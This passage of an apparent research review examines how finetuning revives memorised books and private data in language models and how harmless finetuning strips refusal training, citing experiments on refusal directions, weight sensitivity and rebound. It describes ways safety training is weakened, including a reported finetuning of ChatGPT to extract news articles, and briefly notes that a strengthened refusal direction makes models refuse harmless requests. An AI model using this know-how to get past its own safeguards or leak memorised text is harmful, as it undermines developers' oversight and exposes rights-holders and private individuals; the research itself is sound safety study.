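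The models reproduced runs of several hundred words, which also rules out the possibility that they learned the passages during finetuning. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same added training raised recall of private records from 42 to 63 per cent in a model that had seen them before, but did not raise it in a model that had not.

### Text from pretraining as a trigger

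Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. The results closely matched those from the Murakami models (correlations of at least 0.92 on every measure), so the effect is not specific to Murakami's novels.

They then tried two other kinds of training text, the novels of Virginia Woolf, which are in the public domain, and machine-generated stories. They tested both on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's, while the synthetic stories did much less:

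| Model | Coverage, synthetic stories | Longest run, synthetic stories | Coverage, Murakami | Longest run, Murakami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18 words | 72.3% | 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 64 words | 70.8% | 326 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3% | 90 words | 50.6% | 244 words |

GPT-4o's longest run was also 18 words before any finetuning, so the synthetic stories probably revived nothing in that model. The runs of 64 and 90 words from the other two models are too long to be coincidences. They may reflect a small revival, but Liu and colleagues did not measure a full baseline for either.

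Liu and colleagues conclude that finetuning revives memorised books when the finetuning data overlap with the pretraining data. Woolf's novels are widely available online and were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, whereas the synthetic stories almost certainly were not.

Overlap plausibly matters because a model predicts a memorised text better by reciting it than by composing it. Suppose a model gives each correct next word a probability of 0.3 when it composes a passage from a summary, and 0.9 when it recites the passage from memory. The loss per word, −log p, is then about 1.20 for composing and 0.11 for reciting, so gradient steps on a memorised novel will strengthen whatever leads the model to recite. A new story contains nothing to recite, so training on it does not favour relying on memory. Once training has strengthened recitation in general, the model can recite memorised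 books by any author.

This would also fit the finding by Jain and colleagues that a hidden skill returns when further training makes it useful. It implies that overlap with the pretraining data isn't enough on its own, so a novel that appeared in pretraining but that the model never memorised should be a poor trigger.

However, the evidence for overlap is incomplete, because Woolf's novels differ from synthetic stories in style as well as in familiarity to the model. Cooper points out that training on literary prose might make a model better at turning a detailed summary into wording like that of a real book. The comparison also used only one test book. Finetuning on new novels by human writers would separate the two explanations, since overlap could not be the trigger if those novels revived long passages as well as Woolf's did.

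Kotha and Liang's *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) measured how well models learn new material, though Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that pretraining data can reactivate old knowledge. Kotha and Liang pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text, then finetuned them on small amounts of mathematics, code or instructions, mixed with more web text. The added web text improved performance on the new material. In the best case, finetuning without it would have needed 1.87 times as much new data to do equally well.

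Kotha and Liang suggest that the web text makes the first steps of finetuning more stable and reduces overfitting to a small dataset. They did not test whether the models recalled old documents. Adding web text also helped most when the models had seen little of the target material in pretraining, whereas the finetuned models in the book study were best at recalling popular books, which probably appear many times in pretraining data. The two studies overlap, but Kotha and Liang's results only weakly support the findings on book recall.

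### Associations, style or a lifted ban

Liu and colleagues propose that models store passages as a network of associations, in which an author's name or a description of events leads to the exact text. On this account, finetuning makes recall easier across the whole network.

There is good evidence that meaning guides recall within a book. Of the runs of more than 20 words that GPT-4o recalled, 39.9 per cent came from a different excerpt than the one summarised in the prompt. Excerpts the models recalled by mistake were 4.4 times as likely as random ones to be in the tenth of the book most similar to the prompt. Summaries of 23 different excerpts from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* all prompted recall of the same passage.

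This helps explain how the model can recall a passage from a summary, but not why the same summaries failed before finetuning or how training on one author affects recall of another. Randomly chosen training authors worked about as well as Murakami. If the effect spread through similarities between books, training authors who resembled the test author should work better than those who didn't, so this result suggests a more general change in how the model uses its memory.

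Finetuning may simply make the models write more like published novelists in general, and so reproduce more of their phrases. This probably explains some of the short matches, but it can't explain the long ones. After finetuning on Murakami, GPT-4o produced 551 runs of more than 20 words from Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, but only two from its sequel, *The Testaments*. The author and the finetuning were the same, so the difference must come mainly from what the model had memorised. Coverage of *The Testaments* was still 37.4 per cent, so a book can score that high with almost no long runs.

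Finetuning might also remove the models' restrictions on quoting. All three models refused to reproduce long passages when asked directly, and models can output memorised text once such restrictions are removed. Cooper describes an earlier experiment in which Javier Rando finetuned ChatGPT to weaken its safety training and then extracted parts of *New York Times* articles.

A simple ban does not fit the results with summaries. Before finetuning, GPT-4o did not refuse these prompts but wrote new prose that followed the plot. Finetuning on the synthetic stories trained it on the same task without any refusals, yet its longest run did not change. A general pull toward pretraining behaviour also fits poorly, since the synthetic stories should then have revived more of the books.

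A narrower version of the ban fits better. Instruction tuning may have taught the models to compose instead of reciting, and only training that rewards recitation may reverse this. The memorised text would then still be intact, and a single mechanism would suppress recitation of every book. The results with Llama are consistent with this account, but they don't show what changed inside the model. The most direct test would be to find the change that finetuning on Murakami makes to the internal states and add it to those of the instruction-tuned model while it works from summaries of other books. If the account is right, the long passages should return without any finetuning.

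Gemini also has a filter that sometimes blocked its output and named the book it was about to quote. Finetuning did not remove this filter, so Gemini's scores may understate what it could recall.

### A privacy failure without recalled text

Liu and colleagues also compare their results with *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026), which found that harmless finetuning can make models share private information inappropriately. The resemblance is limited because the tests in *Privacy Collapse* supplied the private information in the model's instructions or its record of earlier conversations. A model could therefore fail by sharing that information without remembering any training data.

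Goel and colleagues created 3,000 tasks for an office assistant and wrote two equally useful responses to each. In one version, the assistant used emails and files whenever they seemed relevant, and in the other it asked for permission first. Neither version contained a privacy violation. They finetuned six models on each version, then tested them on 493 scenarios that required a decision about sharing information. Accuracy fell by an average of 70.2 per cent of its original value after training on the first version, and by less than 1.5 per cent after training on the second.

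Training on emotionally supportive conversations reduced the accuracy of two GPT models by 20 to 24 per cent, while training on school mathematics barely affected it. As with the books, the effect depended on what the finetuning data rewarded. The supportive conversations encouraged close attention to personal details, which may have taught the models to treat such details as free to use.

Goel and colleagues concluded that finetuning overwrites the model's privacy norms, whereas the books remained in the weights. Before and after finetuning, they compared Llama 3 8B's internal states for responses that protected private information with those for responses that leaked it, which gave them a privacy direction at each layer. The directions from before and after finetuning diverged in the later layers and were largely opposite in the last layer (cosine similarity −0.75). Directions for common-sense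 questions hardly changed.

The reversed direction in the last layer is weaker evidence of damage than it seems. That layer feeds directly into the output, so the direction would probably reverse there if the model had become more likely to leak private information, even if it could still identify that information. The divergence in the layers just below is stronger evidence, but it too could reflect a change in which response the model produces.

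Another of their experiments suggests that the norm can survive. They trained models to use information freely when a prompt began with a particular marker, and to ask permission when it didn't. The models leaked more private information when the marker was present, but protected it as usual otherwise. However, that training included many cautious responses, which may have preserved a norm that training on the freer responses alone would have destroyed. Measuring how quickly the careless models relearn caution, compared with a model that never had it, would help settle whether they had lost the norm or only stopped using it.

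## Refusals that disappear after harmless finetuning

Models can also stop refusing harmful requests after finetuning on harmless data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5. Counting only responses that scored 5, the harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing) rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent in Llama-2.

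Refusals weakened more for some kinds of request, such as those about malware and fraud, than for others. A single gate could still produce this pattern. If the gate adds the same push toward refusal to every request, weakening it will end refusals first where that push only slightly outweighed the model's tendency to comply.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the models had forgotten their safety training, or that training for helpfulness had worked against it. Their tests measured only outputs, so they could not show what had changed inside the models.

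### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, examined the internal workings of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested three versions of each model, the released one and two with different amounts of extra training on refusals, then finetuned each version on 100 harmless examples. The table below includes MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

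| Model | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama, some extra refusal training | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, much extra refusal training | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, some extra refusal training | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
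| Qwen, much extra refusal training | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

The extra refusal training cut harmful compliance to zero but gave little protection against later finetuning. After finetuning, only the Llama model with the most extra refusal training was safer than the finetuned version of the released model.

General ability declined much less than refusal, though the loss was not trivial. The released Llama model lost nearly a third of its above-chance score on MMLU. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues trained both models on science questions before the harmless finetuning. The harmless finetuning then reduced accuracy on those questions from 90.9 to 77.4 per cent in Llama and from 96.1 to 91.4 per cent in Qwen, an average relative loss of about 10 per cent.

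The comparison between refusals and knowledge is somewhat uneven because every harmless example shows the model answering a request. Training on these examples directly reinforces answering, which competes with refusing, but does not reinforce wrong answers to science questions.

Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of refusals on a few unusual examples in harmless data that push the weights against safety training. Guo and colleagues therefore finetuned on examples that conflicted with safety training as little as possible. These did less damage than random examples in five of six comparisons, so conflict does make the problem worse. But even the low-conflict examples raised harmful compliance to between 53 and 71 per cent.

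### How sensitive refusals are to the weights

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training builds a route from the model's recognition of harm to a refusal. On this account, harmless finetuning disrupts the end of the route but leaves the recognition intact. The route is a gate of the kind Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

Their first evidence comes from Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. For each example, the researchers compute the gradient g of the log-probability of a chosen answer, and then average over examples:

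F = average of ggᵀ

A small change Δθ in the weights changes the output probabilities by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue λ measures how sensitive the model is to changes in that direction. Moving the weights a distance α along an eigenvector changes the outputs by ½λα². A move of 0.1 changes them by 0.5 if λ is 100, but only by 0.005 if λ is 1.

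Guo and colleagues measured this sensitivity separately for refusals and for answers to science questions. In each part of the network, they compared the most sensitive direction with the total for the 64 most sensitive directions. On average, that one direction accounted for 49.1% of the total for refusals and 27.1% for science answers. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. If refusals depend so heavily on a few directions, an update that moves along one of them could disturb many refusals at once.

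Part of the difference may come simply from wording. Refusals use nearly the same words every time, while science answers vary, so the gradients for refusals would tend to point the same way however the model stores its safety training.

After the harmless finetuning, sensitivity for refusals fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer, compared with a 1.2-fold rise there for science answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that finetuning makes the end of the route fragile.

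The increase could also be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The measurement uses the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, and this gradient grows as refusals become less likely. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.9, the squared gradient with respect to that token's score is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If finetuning lowers the probability to 0.5, the squared gradient is 0.25, 25 times as large.

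This would also explain how refusals could collapse even though the extra refusal training had reduced sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers, which should have made them harder to disturb. A model that is almost certain to refuse has small gradients on refusals. However, the lower probability of refusing does not explain why sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers, so the location of the increase still points to the end of the network.

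### A refusal signal that loses to compliance

The next test used the logit lens, which applies a model's readout to its internal state after an earlier layer to show which tokens that state already favours. Guo and colleagues applied it at the position where the answer begins and compared the highest score among tokens that usually open a refusal with the highest score among tokens that usually open a compliant answer.

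In the safety-trained model, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score. After harmless finetuning, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the model answered.

Finetuning would produce this result if it pushed the model equally toward answering every request, outweighing a gate that still worked. Measuring the same scores on harmless requests would show whether the push was equal.

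The logit lens only observes a model, so Guo and colleagues also intervened, using activation patching. They ran the safety-trained and finetuned models on the same harmful request. After a given layer, they copied the safety-trained model's state at the start of the answer into the finetuned model and let the remaining layers run. If m is the refusal score minus the compliance score, the effect of the patch is

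(m after patching − m of finetuned model) / (m of safety-trained model − m of finetuned model)

For example, if m is −4 in the finetuned model and 6 in the safety-trained one, a patch that raises it to 5.69 has an effect of 9.69/10, or 96.9 per cent. A patch after the last layer had an effect of this size. The opposite patch, from the finetuned model into the safety-trained one, made m negative.

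The 96.9 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the patch is applied after the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the readout remain. The patch therefore gives the finetuned model a nearly finished answer, and the result mainly shows that finetuning had barely changed the readout.

Patches after earlier layers are more informative. They restored less of the refusal margin, and their effect grew with depth. The finetuned model's later layers must therefore have moved the patched state back toward compliance, either because their weights had changed or because they used information from the unpatched tokens of the request.

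### Refusals that return after ten examples

Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to zero after finetuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after finetuning on 5,000. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had kept the ability to refuse.

The quick return of refusals fits their account, but they did not compare it with a model that had never had safety training, so nobody can calculate a saving in Ebbinghaus's sense. Such a model might also learn to refuse quickly, because refusing is easy to learn when the same few words work for every harmful request. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* gives better evidence of a saving, because it reports that safety training works faster the second time.

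The recovered models kept most of their scores on general tests, although one Llama model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Guo and colleagues did not measure how often these models refused harmless requests, so a general tendency to refuse could explain some of the recovery.

Safety examples seem to do less when a model sees them alongside the harmless data than after it. Qi and colleagues mixed 1,000 of them into the harmless training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the model still complied with 22.1 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 31.8 per cent without them. In the later experiment, the safety examples came last, when no other data were training the model to answer. The two experiments also used different models, so the order may not fully explain the difference.

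Guo and colleagues brought back some refusals without any training. When they made each response begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", compliance with harmful requests fell from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one Llama model and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the other. They argue that the model must have kept its knowledge about safety, because such a phrase contains none.

An earlier experiment weakens this argument. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, did the same with pretrained models that had received no safety training. Starting the models' responses with "I cannot" reduced harmful compliance from 68.6 to 16.4 per cent in Llama-2 7B and from 85.4 to 8.7 per cent in Gemma 7B. The models had learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. A finetuned model that completes a refusal may therefore be relying on what it learned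 in pretraining, even if it has lost everything it learned in safety training.

### Safety training at the start of an answer

The same experiment suggests how safety training might change very little and still appear to work. The probability of a harmful answer is roughly

P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose that before safety training, a model starts to comply with a harmful request 90 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of those replies go on to give a harmful answer. The model then gives a harmful answer 72 per cent of the time. If safety training lowers the first figure to 1 per cent and leaves the second unchanged, harmful answers fall to 0.8 per cent. Later finetuning can bring them back just by making compliant openings likely again.

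Qi, Panda and colleagues found that current safety training comes close to this. They measured how much the predictions of safety-trained models differed from those of their pretrained versions at each token of a harmful answer, and found a much larger difference over the first few tokens than later. Once a response had begun harmfully, the chance that the model would continue it rose quickly from near zero to more than half.

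They also found that refusals lasted longer when later finetuning was limited in how far it could change the first few tokens of a response. This is the best evidence that those tokens matter to the loss of refusals, because it comes from an intervention. Harmless finetuning probably acts on the same tokens, since it trains the model to begin its responses by helping.

Safety training can go deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in stages made suppression of harmful text 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens.

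Models also seem to keep recognising harm after they have begun to comply. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a linear probe can detect that a response is harmful even deep into the text, and the signal gets clearer as the response gets longer. The probe has to read the model's state at an inserted marker, such as the one that normally opens the assistant's turn, because the signal is much weaker at the tokens of the response itself.

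### One direction for refusal

A gate could also be simple inside the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, they found one activation direction whose removal made the model answer harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, refusals fell from 95 to 1 per cent. Strengthening the direction made models refuse harmless requests too, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

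Removing the direction barely changed most measures of general ability. A test of truthfulness was the exception, and its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. We would expect general ability to stay mostly the same if refusal only blocks harmful answers that the models can already write.

The direction was also present before safety training. In four models, the pretrained version's internal states lay further along this direction for harmful requests than for harmless ones, although pretrained models do not refuse. Safety training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. This combines two of the explanations, since training used a general feature to build a gate.

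It also limits what we can conclude from an intact signal. If a finetuned model still represents a request as harmful, that representation may come from pretraining, so it does not show that any safety training survived. Safety training added the connection from the signal to the refusal, and harmless finetuning would have to disrupt that connection to remove the refusal.

The connection may have several parts. After the direction was removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9 per cent of harmful requests, but with only 4.4 per cent when the prompt included the model's default safety instructions. Glass and colleagues' models also regained refusals with almost none of the deleted direction restored.

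*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This suggests that the directions have a common core. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, which Guo and colleagues' account requires to be possible.

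### Whether safety has directions of its own

If a small gate controls refusals, engineers might be able to find it in the weights and protect it during later training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, then measured what share of the weight changes from later finetuning fell in those directions. The share was about the same for finetuning on mathematics as for finetuning on harmful answers.

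They also finetuned models on mathematics mixed with some harmful answers, and kept only part of the resulting weight change. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, keeping the half of the directions that safety training had used most raised mathematics accuracy from 47 to 55 per cent and the average harmfulness score from 1.55 to 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping a random half raised them to only 52 per cent and 1.68. The directions that safety training had used most made both useful and harmful learning more effective, and removing them weakened both.

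These results contradict the idea of a separable gate, one with its own directions that engineers could protect or delete without affecting anything else. A gate could still control access to suppressed behaviours while sharing its directions with other abilities.

The tests would also miss some kinds of gate, because Ponkshe and colleagues compared only the output directions of the weight changes. A weight change also has input directions, as in Jain and colleagues' analysis of safety training. Two changes could move the output in the same way but respond to entirely different inputs, and a safety gate is selective in which inputs it responds to.

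Their test of internal states has a similar limit. They found that harmful and harmless prompts shared their main directions of variation, and that two sets of harmful prompts were sometimes no more similar to each other than to mathematics problems. But two groups can vary mainly in the same direction and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose the states in both groups range from −10 to 10 on one axis, while on a second axis one group is always at 0 and the other always at 1. Both groups vary mainly along the first axis, but the second separates them perfectly. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found could be like the second axis.

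### Updates that curve toward sensitive directions

A simple geometric argument suggests that harmless finetuning should have little effect on refusals. If refusals depend on d directions in a model with n weights, then on average only d/n of a random update's squared length lies in those directions. With 100 such directions and eight billion weights, that is one part in 80 million.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this is false reassurance, because training does not follow a straight line. Suppose that refusals depend on a direction y but not on a direction x, and that the finetuning loss is

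L = −x − cxy

where c is a constant. At the starting point, x and y are both zero. The gradient there has no component along y, so training at first moves only x. As x grows, the gradient along y becomes −cx, and training begins to move y as well. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the damage to refusals is ½λy², it comes to λc²t⁴/8, so training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage.

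Springer and colleagues prove a more general version of this result under three conditions. Refusals must depend strongly on a few directions, the first update must be almost perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the finetuning loss must turn later updates toward them. They call the resulting damage inevitable, but the third condition already assumes harmful curvature. They did not measure this curvature because doing so would have taken too much computation.

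They instead calculated how much the total weight change from each finetuning run overlapped with the directions to which safety was most sensitive. With full finetuning, the overlap mostly distinguished very damaging data from data that did little damage, but with LoRA it did not. Even a high overlap would not show that the path had curved, because an update that pointed toward the sensitive directions from the start would also have one.

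The damage also varied between models. After full finetuning on school mathematics, the average harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in a Llama model with 3 billion. With LoRA, the Llama model's score did not rise.

This argument is compatible with a gate, whether or not the gate is separable. Its premise, that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, is similar to that of Guo and colleagues. But it undermines the idea that a gate is safe from data that do not initially activate it. As finetuning changes the layers below the gate, harmless inputs may start to activate it, and later steps can then alter it.

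Curvature could therefore explain why examples chosen for low conflict still broke refusals. But curvature may not be needed to explain this, since training on helpful answers can push a model toward compliance from the first step. The curvature theory also requires high sensitivity at the start, which is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' finding that refusal training had made the model much less sensitive.

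### Different benchmarks and judges

The apparent damage depends partly on how researchers measure it. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used LoRA to finetune four small models on five harmless datasets, then tested them on 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. Qwen 3 4B's overall rate of harmful responses fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent.

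The results also depended on the judge. One judge counted any response that complied with the request, while the other, Llama Guard, counted only responses with harmful content. In the smallest model, the compliance measure rose during training while the Llama Guard measure fell.

Models finetuned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe even though they were not meaningful answers. After such training, Qwen 3 4B had a measured harmfulness rate of 48.7 per cent.

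LoRA may explain why Vishnubhotla and colleagues found smaller effects than Guo and colleagues. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the released Llama model complied with 2.4 per cent of harmful requests after LoRA finetuning on 100 examples, compared with 75.4 per cent after full finetuning. The LoRA rate rose with more data, reaching 44.8 per cent after 5,000 examples.

A faulty judge is unlikely to explain the main result of full finetuning on 100 examples, because the refusal and compliance scores inside the model also changed. The results after 5,000 examples are harder to interpret, because the fully finetuned Llama models scored only 28 to 31 per cent on MMLU, close to guessing, and Guo and colleagues did not check whether the models' responses to harmful requests still made sense.

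Their benchmarks also give different estimates of how much safety training the finetuning undid. On the main benchmark, harmful compliance in the Llama model with the most extra refusal training rose from 0 to 59.6 per cent after the harmless finetuning, far above the released model's 6.2 per cent. On StrongReject, the same model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 90 to 47 per cent, close to the released model's 45 per cent. Finetuning therefore removed much of the original safety training by the first measure, but little more than the extra training by the second.

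## Whether finetuned models are pulled back toward earlier training

A gate explains how a suppressed behaviour can return quickly, but not why training on unrelated data should open it. Such training could just as well strengthen refusals or leave them unchanged. Three groups of researchers have proposed that finetuned models tend to move back toward an earlier state. One group attributes this to the amount of pretraining data, another to a direction that early training left behind, and the third to the model's current outputs.

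### The hold of the larger dataset

Ji and colleagues start from the equivalence between prediction and compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token the model gives probability p, so a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. They treat a language model as a compressor with limited capacity that learns the pretraining data, the safety data and a small third dataset all at once. Its output probabilities are then averages over the three datasets, weighted by size. They derive from this that when the third dataset grows slightly, the fit to each other dataset changes in inverse proportion to the size of that other dataset, and they base their comparison to springs on this relationship.

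The same ratio follows from a simpler argument. A model that has learned two datasets together minimises N₁L₁ + N₂L₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the datasets and L₁ and L₂ are the average losses on them. At a minimum, a small change to the weights leaves this sum the same, to a first approximation:

N₁ΔL₁ + N₂ΔL₂ = 0

The loss on the smaller dataset therefore changes N₁/N₂ times as much as the loss on the larger one, but in the opposite direction. The published theorem gives both changes the same sign because its proof drops a term as large as the difference it calculates. The comparison to springs in series is also misleading, because those springs all stretch together, whereas the two losses move in opposite directions.

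Suppose that the pretraining data contain 900 replies to some request, of which 810 answer it and 90 refuse, and that the safety data contain 100 replies, all refusals. A model that fits all 1,000 refuses 19 per cent of the time. Adding ten unrelated examples, half of them refusals, raises this to 19.3 per cent. The loss falls by 0.016 on the safety data and rises by 0.0018, about a ninth as much, on the pretraining data. The safety data are more sensitive, as Ji and colleagues argue, but here the added examples move the model toward the safety data.

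A larger problem is that the argument does not account for the order of training. Developers train on safety data last, usually with little or no pretraining data alongside, and the resulting model might refuse 99 per cent of the time instead of 19. Training on all the data again would bring the rate back toward 19 per cent, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the same from training on different data.

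### Tests of resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, which they call resistance, is that a model is easier to train back toward an earlier state than forward to a later one. They finetuned three Llama models on successive thirds of a dataset, saved a copy after each third, and collected each copy's answers to held-out prompts. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and the reverse. Training backward gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2 7B finetuned on general instructions, for example, the loss was 0.167 when the last copy trained on the first copy's answers, and 0.235 the other way round. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

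The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier copies' answers may just be easier for any model to predict. All the copies came from finetuning, so the comparisons did not test for a return to the pretrained model itself.

The second prediction, rebound, is that more thoroughly trained behaviour disappears faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 favourable film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more first-stage training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in copies of TinyLlama saved later in pretraining. The pattern also appeared in a model with 72 billion weights and when the negative examples came first.

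These experiments cannot separate a pull toward earlier training from the effect of the second dataset, which directly taught the opposite behaviour. Larger models and models with more pretraining may also learn any new behaviour faster. The worse final scores could also arise because training on 10,000 favourable film reviews teaches a model a lot about film reviews, which should help it write hostile ones. A useful control would measure how quickly the same models learn an equally unfamiliar behaviour that does not return them to an earlier one.

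*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) later took the spring analogy quite literally, attributing rebound to a restoring force that grows as safety training takes a model further from its pretrained state. However, such a force does not follow from the compression theorem.

### A direction set by early training

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas tested directly whether finetuning moves a model back toward earlier training. They propose that large early phases of training create broad regions of behaviour, and that later safety training moves a model only a short way out of them. They used a model's training history to derive a reversion direction, v_rev, which points back toward a stand-in for the early region. They then finetuned safety-trained models on harmless data and compared the change in the models' internal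 states with this direction. The cosine similarity was 0.429 after one update and 0.647 by the twentieth.

All 24 of their measurements, taken from different runs and steps, were above the 99th percentile for random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that threshold is a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, which many changes unrelated to a model's past would also exceed. A better baseline would be the change that the same finetuning makes in a model with a different history.

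Blocking the movement is a stronger test. When Poppi and Lukas prevented the models from moving along v_rev, the similarity at step 100 dropped from 0.648 to −0.211, and harmfulness fell by more than half with little loss of performance on the new task, so movement along this direction accounted for much of the harm. However, removing only that component should leave a similarity near zero. The negative value suggests that the blocked models moved away from their earlier state, which may explain some of the reduction in harmfulness.

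Poppi and Lukas do not claim that v_rev is the only direction relevant to safety, or that they observed the early region directly. Their intervention also does not show why models move this way. Harmless finetuning data consist mostly of helpful answers, and an earlier version of a model probably differs from the safety-trained one partly because it is more willing to answer. Learning to answer would then move the model along v_rev even if earlier training did not pull it back.

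A model may also lose its safety training without returning to its earlier state. Yang, Zhang and colleagues defined the alignment direction as the difference between the weights of an aligned model and an unaligned one. Weight changes perpendicular to this direction quickly damaged safety, while changes along it largely preserved safety. They studied weights rather than internal states, so the two results can both be true, but damage from perpendicular changes is hard to describe as a return to an earlier state.

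### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong, in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive the change in behaviour from the gradient step itself. They define the alignment score S as the probability that a model's output belongs to some chosen set, such as safe answers. The simplest case is a model that produces a single token. Let u be its distribution over tokens when the output is aligned and v its distribution when it is not. The model's overall distribution is then

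π = Su + (1 − S)v

Raising the score of an aligned token i by a small amount raises S by S(1 − S)uᵢ times that amount. Raising the score of a non-aligned token lowers S by S(1 − S)vᵢ times the amount. If the new data contain each token with frequency p, a gradient step changes the scores by ηK(p − π), where the matrix K, called the kernel, measures how much training on one token or prompt affects the scores for another. Together these give

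ΔS = ηS(1 − S) (u − v)·K(p − π)

Huang and colleagues split this into two parts. The driving force, (u − v)·Kp, depends on the new data. The rebound force, −(u − v)·Kπ, depends on what the model already does. If K is the identity matrix, training on a token affects only that token's score, and the rebound force becomes

−S Σuᵢ² + (1 − S) Σvᵢ²

The sum of squared probabilities is larger when a distribution is narrower. Suppose that 90 per cent of a model's outputs are aligned and the non-aligned ones are spread evenly over ten tokens, so that Σvᵢ² = 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If all the aligned outputs use one token, Σuᵢ² is 1 and the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the aligned outputs are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. A model that always refuses in the same words should therefore be much easier to disturb than one that refuses in many ways.

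The rebound force can't move a model by itself. The two forces add up to the prediction error, p − π. If the new data match the model's current outputs, p equals π, so the rebound force cancels the driving force of +0.89 or +0.08 and nothing changes. Neither force includes a term for the pretraining data. If the new data contained every token equally often, the driving force would be zero and the model would drift toward giving every token equal probability, whatever it had done before safety training.

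### Narrow refusals disappear faster

Huang and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B lose their safety training faster when that training is narrow. They trained copies of each model on four sets of safe replies to the same harmful requests: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, replies written by another model, and those replies rewritten in ten styles. They then finetuned every copy either on harmful answers or on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Among copies that started with equal safety rates, those with narrower safety training lost their safety faster on both datasets, so a difference in starting safety can't explain the result.

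Huang and colleagues trained every model on Alpaca so that it could follow instructions, then gave it safety training, then trained it on Alpaca again. The last step repeated an earlier stage of training, so the test does not show what unfamiliar data would do. This limits what looks like the best evidence for a pull, because the Alpaca data neither teach harmful answers nor mention safety.

They also reason that data unrelated to safety produce only a small driving force and so expose the rebound. But both forces depend on K, so both are small if training on a harmless prompt hardly affects harmful ones. If the model already predicts the harmless answer well, the two forces nearly cancel, leaving only its error on the harmless prompt. For example, a model trained on one fixed refusal might also refuse a fifth of harmless requests. Alpaca contains few refusals, so each step of finetuning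 on it would lower the score of that one sentence, on harmful requests too. A model with many ways of refusing has no single sentence whose score would fall like this. Measuring how often each model refused harmless requests would show whether this shift, shared by harmless and harmful requests, explains the result.

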